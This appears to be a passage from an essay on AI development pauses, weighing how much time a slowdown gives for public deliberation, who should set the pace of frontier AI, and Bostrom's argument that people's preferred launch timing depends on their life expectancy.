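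Extra time for safety can protect people's choices, because people who have lost control of AI cannot decide anything. It is hard to see how they could agree on the future they want first and make the systems safe afterwards. But the two kinds of work need different people. Alignment researchers can't settle what pensions, schools or the rights of digital minds should look like, and citizens who discuss those questions don't take time away from research. A government could therefore begin a public debate on the first day of a waiting period.

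A slowdown would have to last more than 90 days to give people more say. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly began to discuss abortion law in November 2016, and the country voted on the question in May 2018. That was about eighteen months for one issue in one small country, even though decades of argument had already made the choices familiar. AI tools such as the Habermas Machine might shorten the discussions, but people would still need time to read, campaign and vote. If Lifland's estimates are right, Amodei's waiting period would give people less than a third of the time Ireland took.

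A short delay could still be useful for smaller decisions. In three months, a legislature could hold hearings on a new model and keep the police or the army from using it until legislators had passed a law. The legislature could also start slower work that would otherwise begin too late, as MacAskill hopes a month-long pause would do on the way to viatopia. Somebody outside the companies would have to know what the new model could do, so Amodei's evaluators are important for public choice as well as safety, if they can publish what they find.

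### Who sets the pace?

For now, a few executives decide how fast the most capable AI advances. Anthropic chose a 14-day wait, and OpenAI chose when to stop and restart its training. Both companies want governments to have a larger role. Amodei would give a qualified agency the power to lengthen the wait and would let the government block models that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects this to involve many difficult judgement calls, but he supports it because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

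An agency could not find one pace that suited everyone, because people with different life expectancies could agree on every fact and still want different policies. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence is 50 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year. If Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do, his formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should want to launch it in about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly thirteen years. People who are poor or ill also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so Bostrom argues that policymakers who give extra weight to the worst off should move faster.

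That conclusion would be more convincing if the worst off had reached it themselves. Poor people may doubt that they would receive the new treatments, and old people may care more about what happens to their grandchildren than about living for centuries. Bostrom accepts that people's actual preferences can differ from their interests as his model calculates them. But he also worries that if the people in charge of the launch were always healthy and comfortable enough to wait, they might put it off forever while others died.

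An American agency would answer to American voters, although its decisions would affect everyone. People elsewhere might get some influence through an international agreement, but the main parties to the agreements that Amodei and Lifland propose are the United States, its allies and China. A slower pace would give other governments more time to ask to join the negotiations, though neither plan guarantees them a place.
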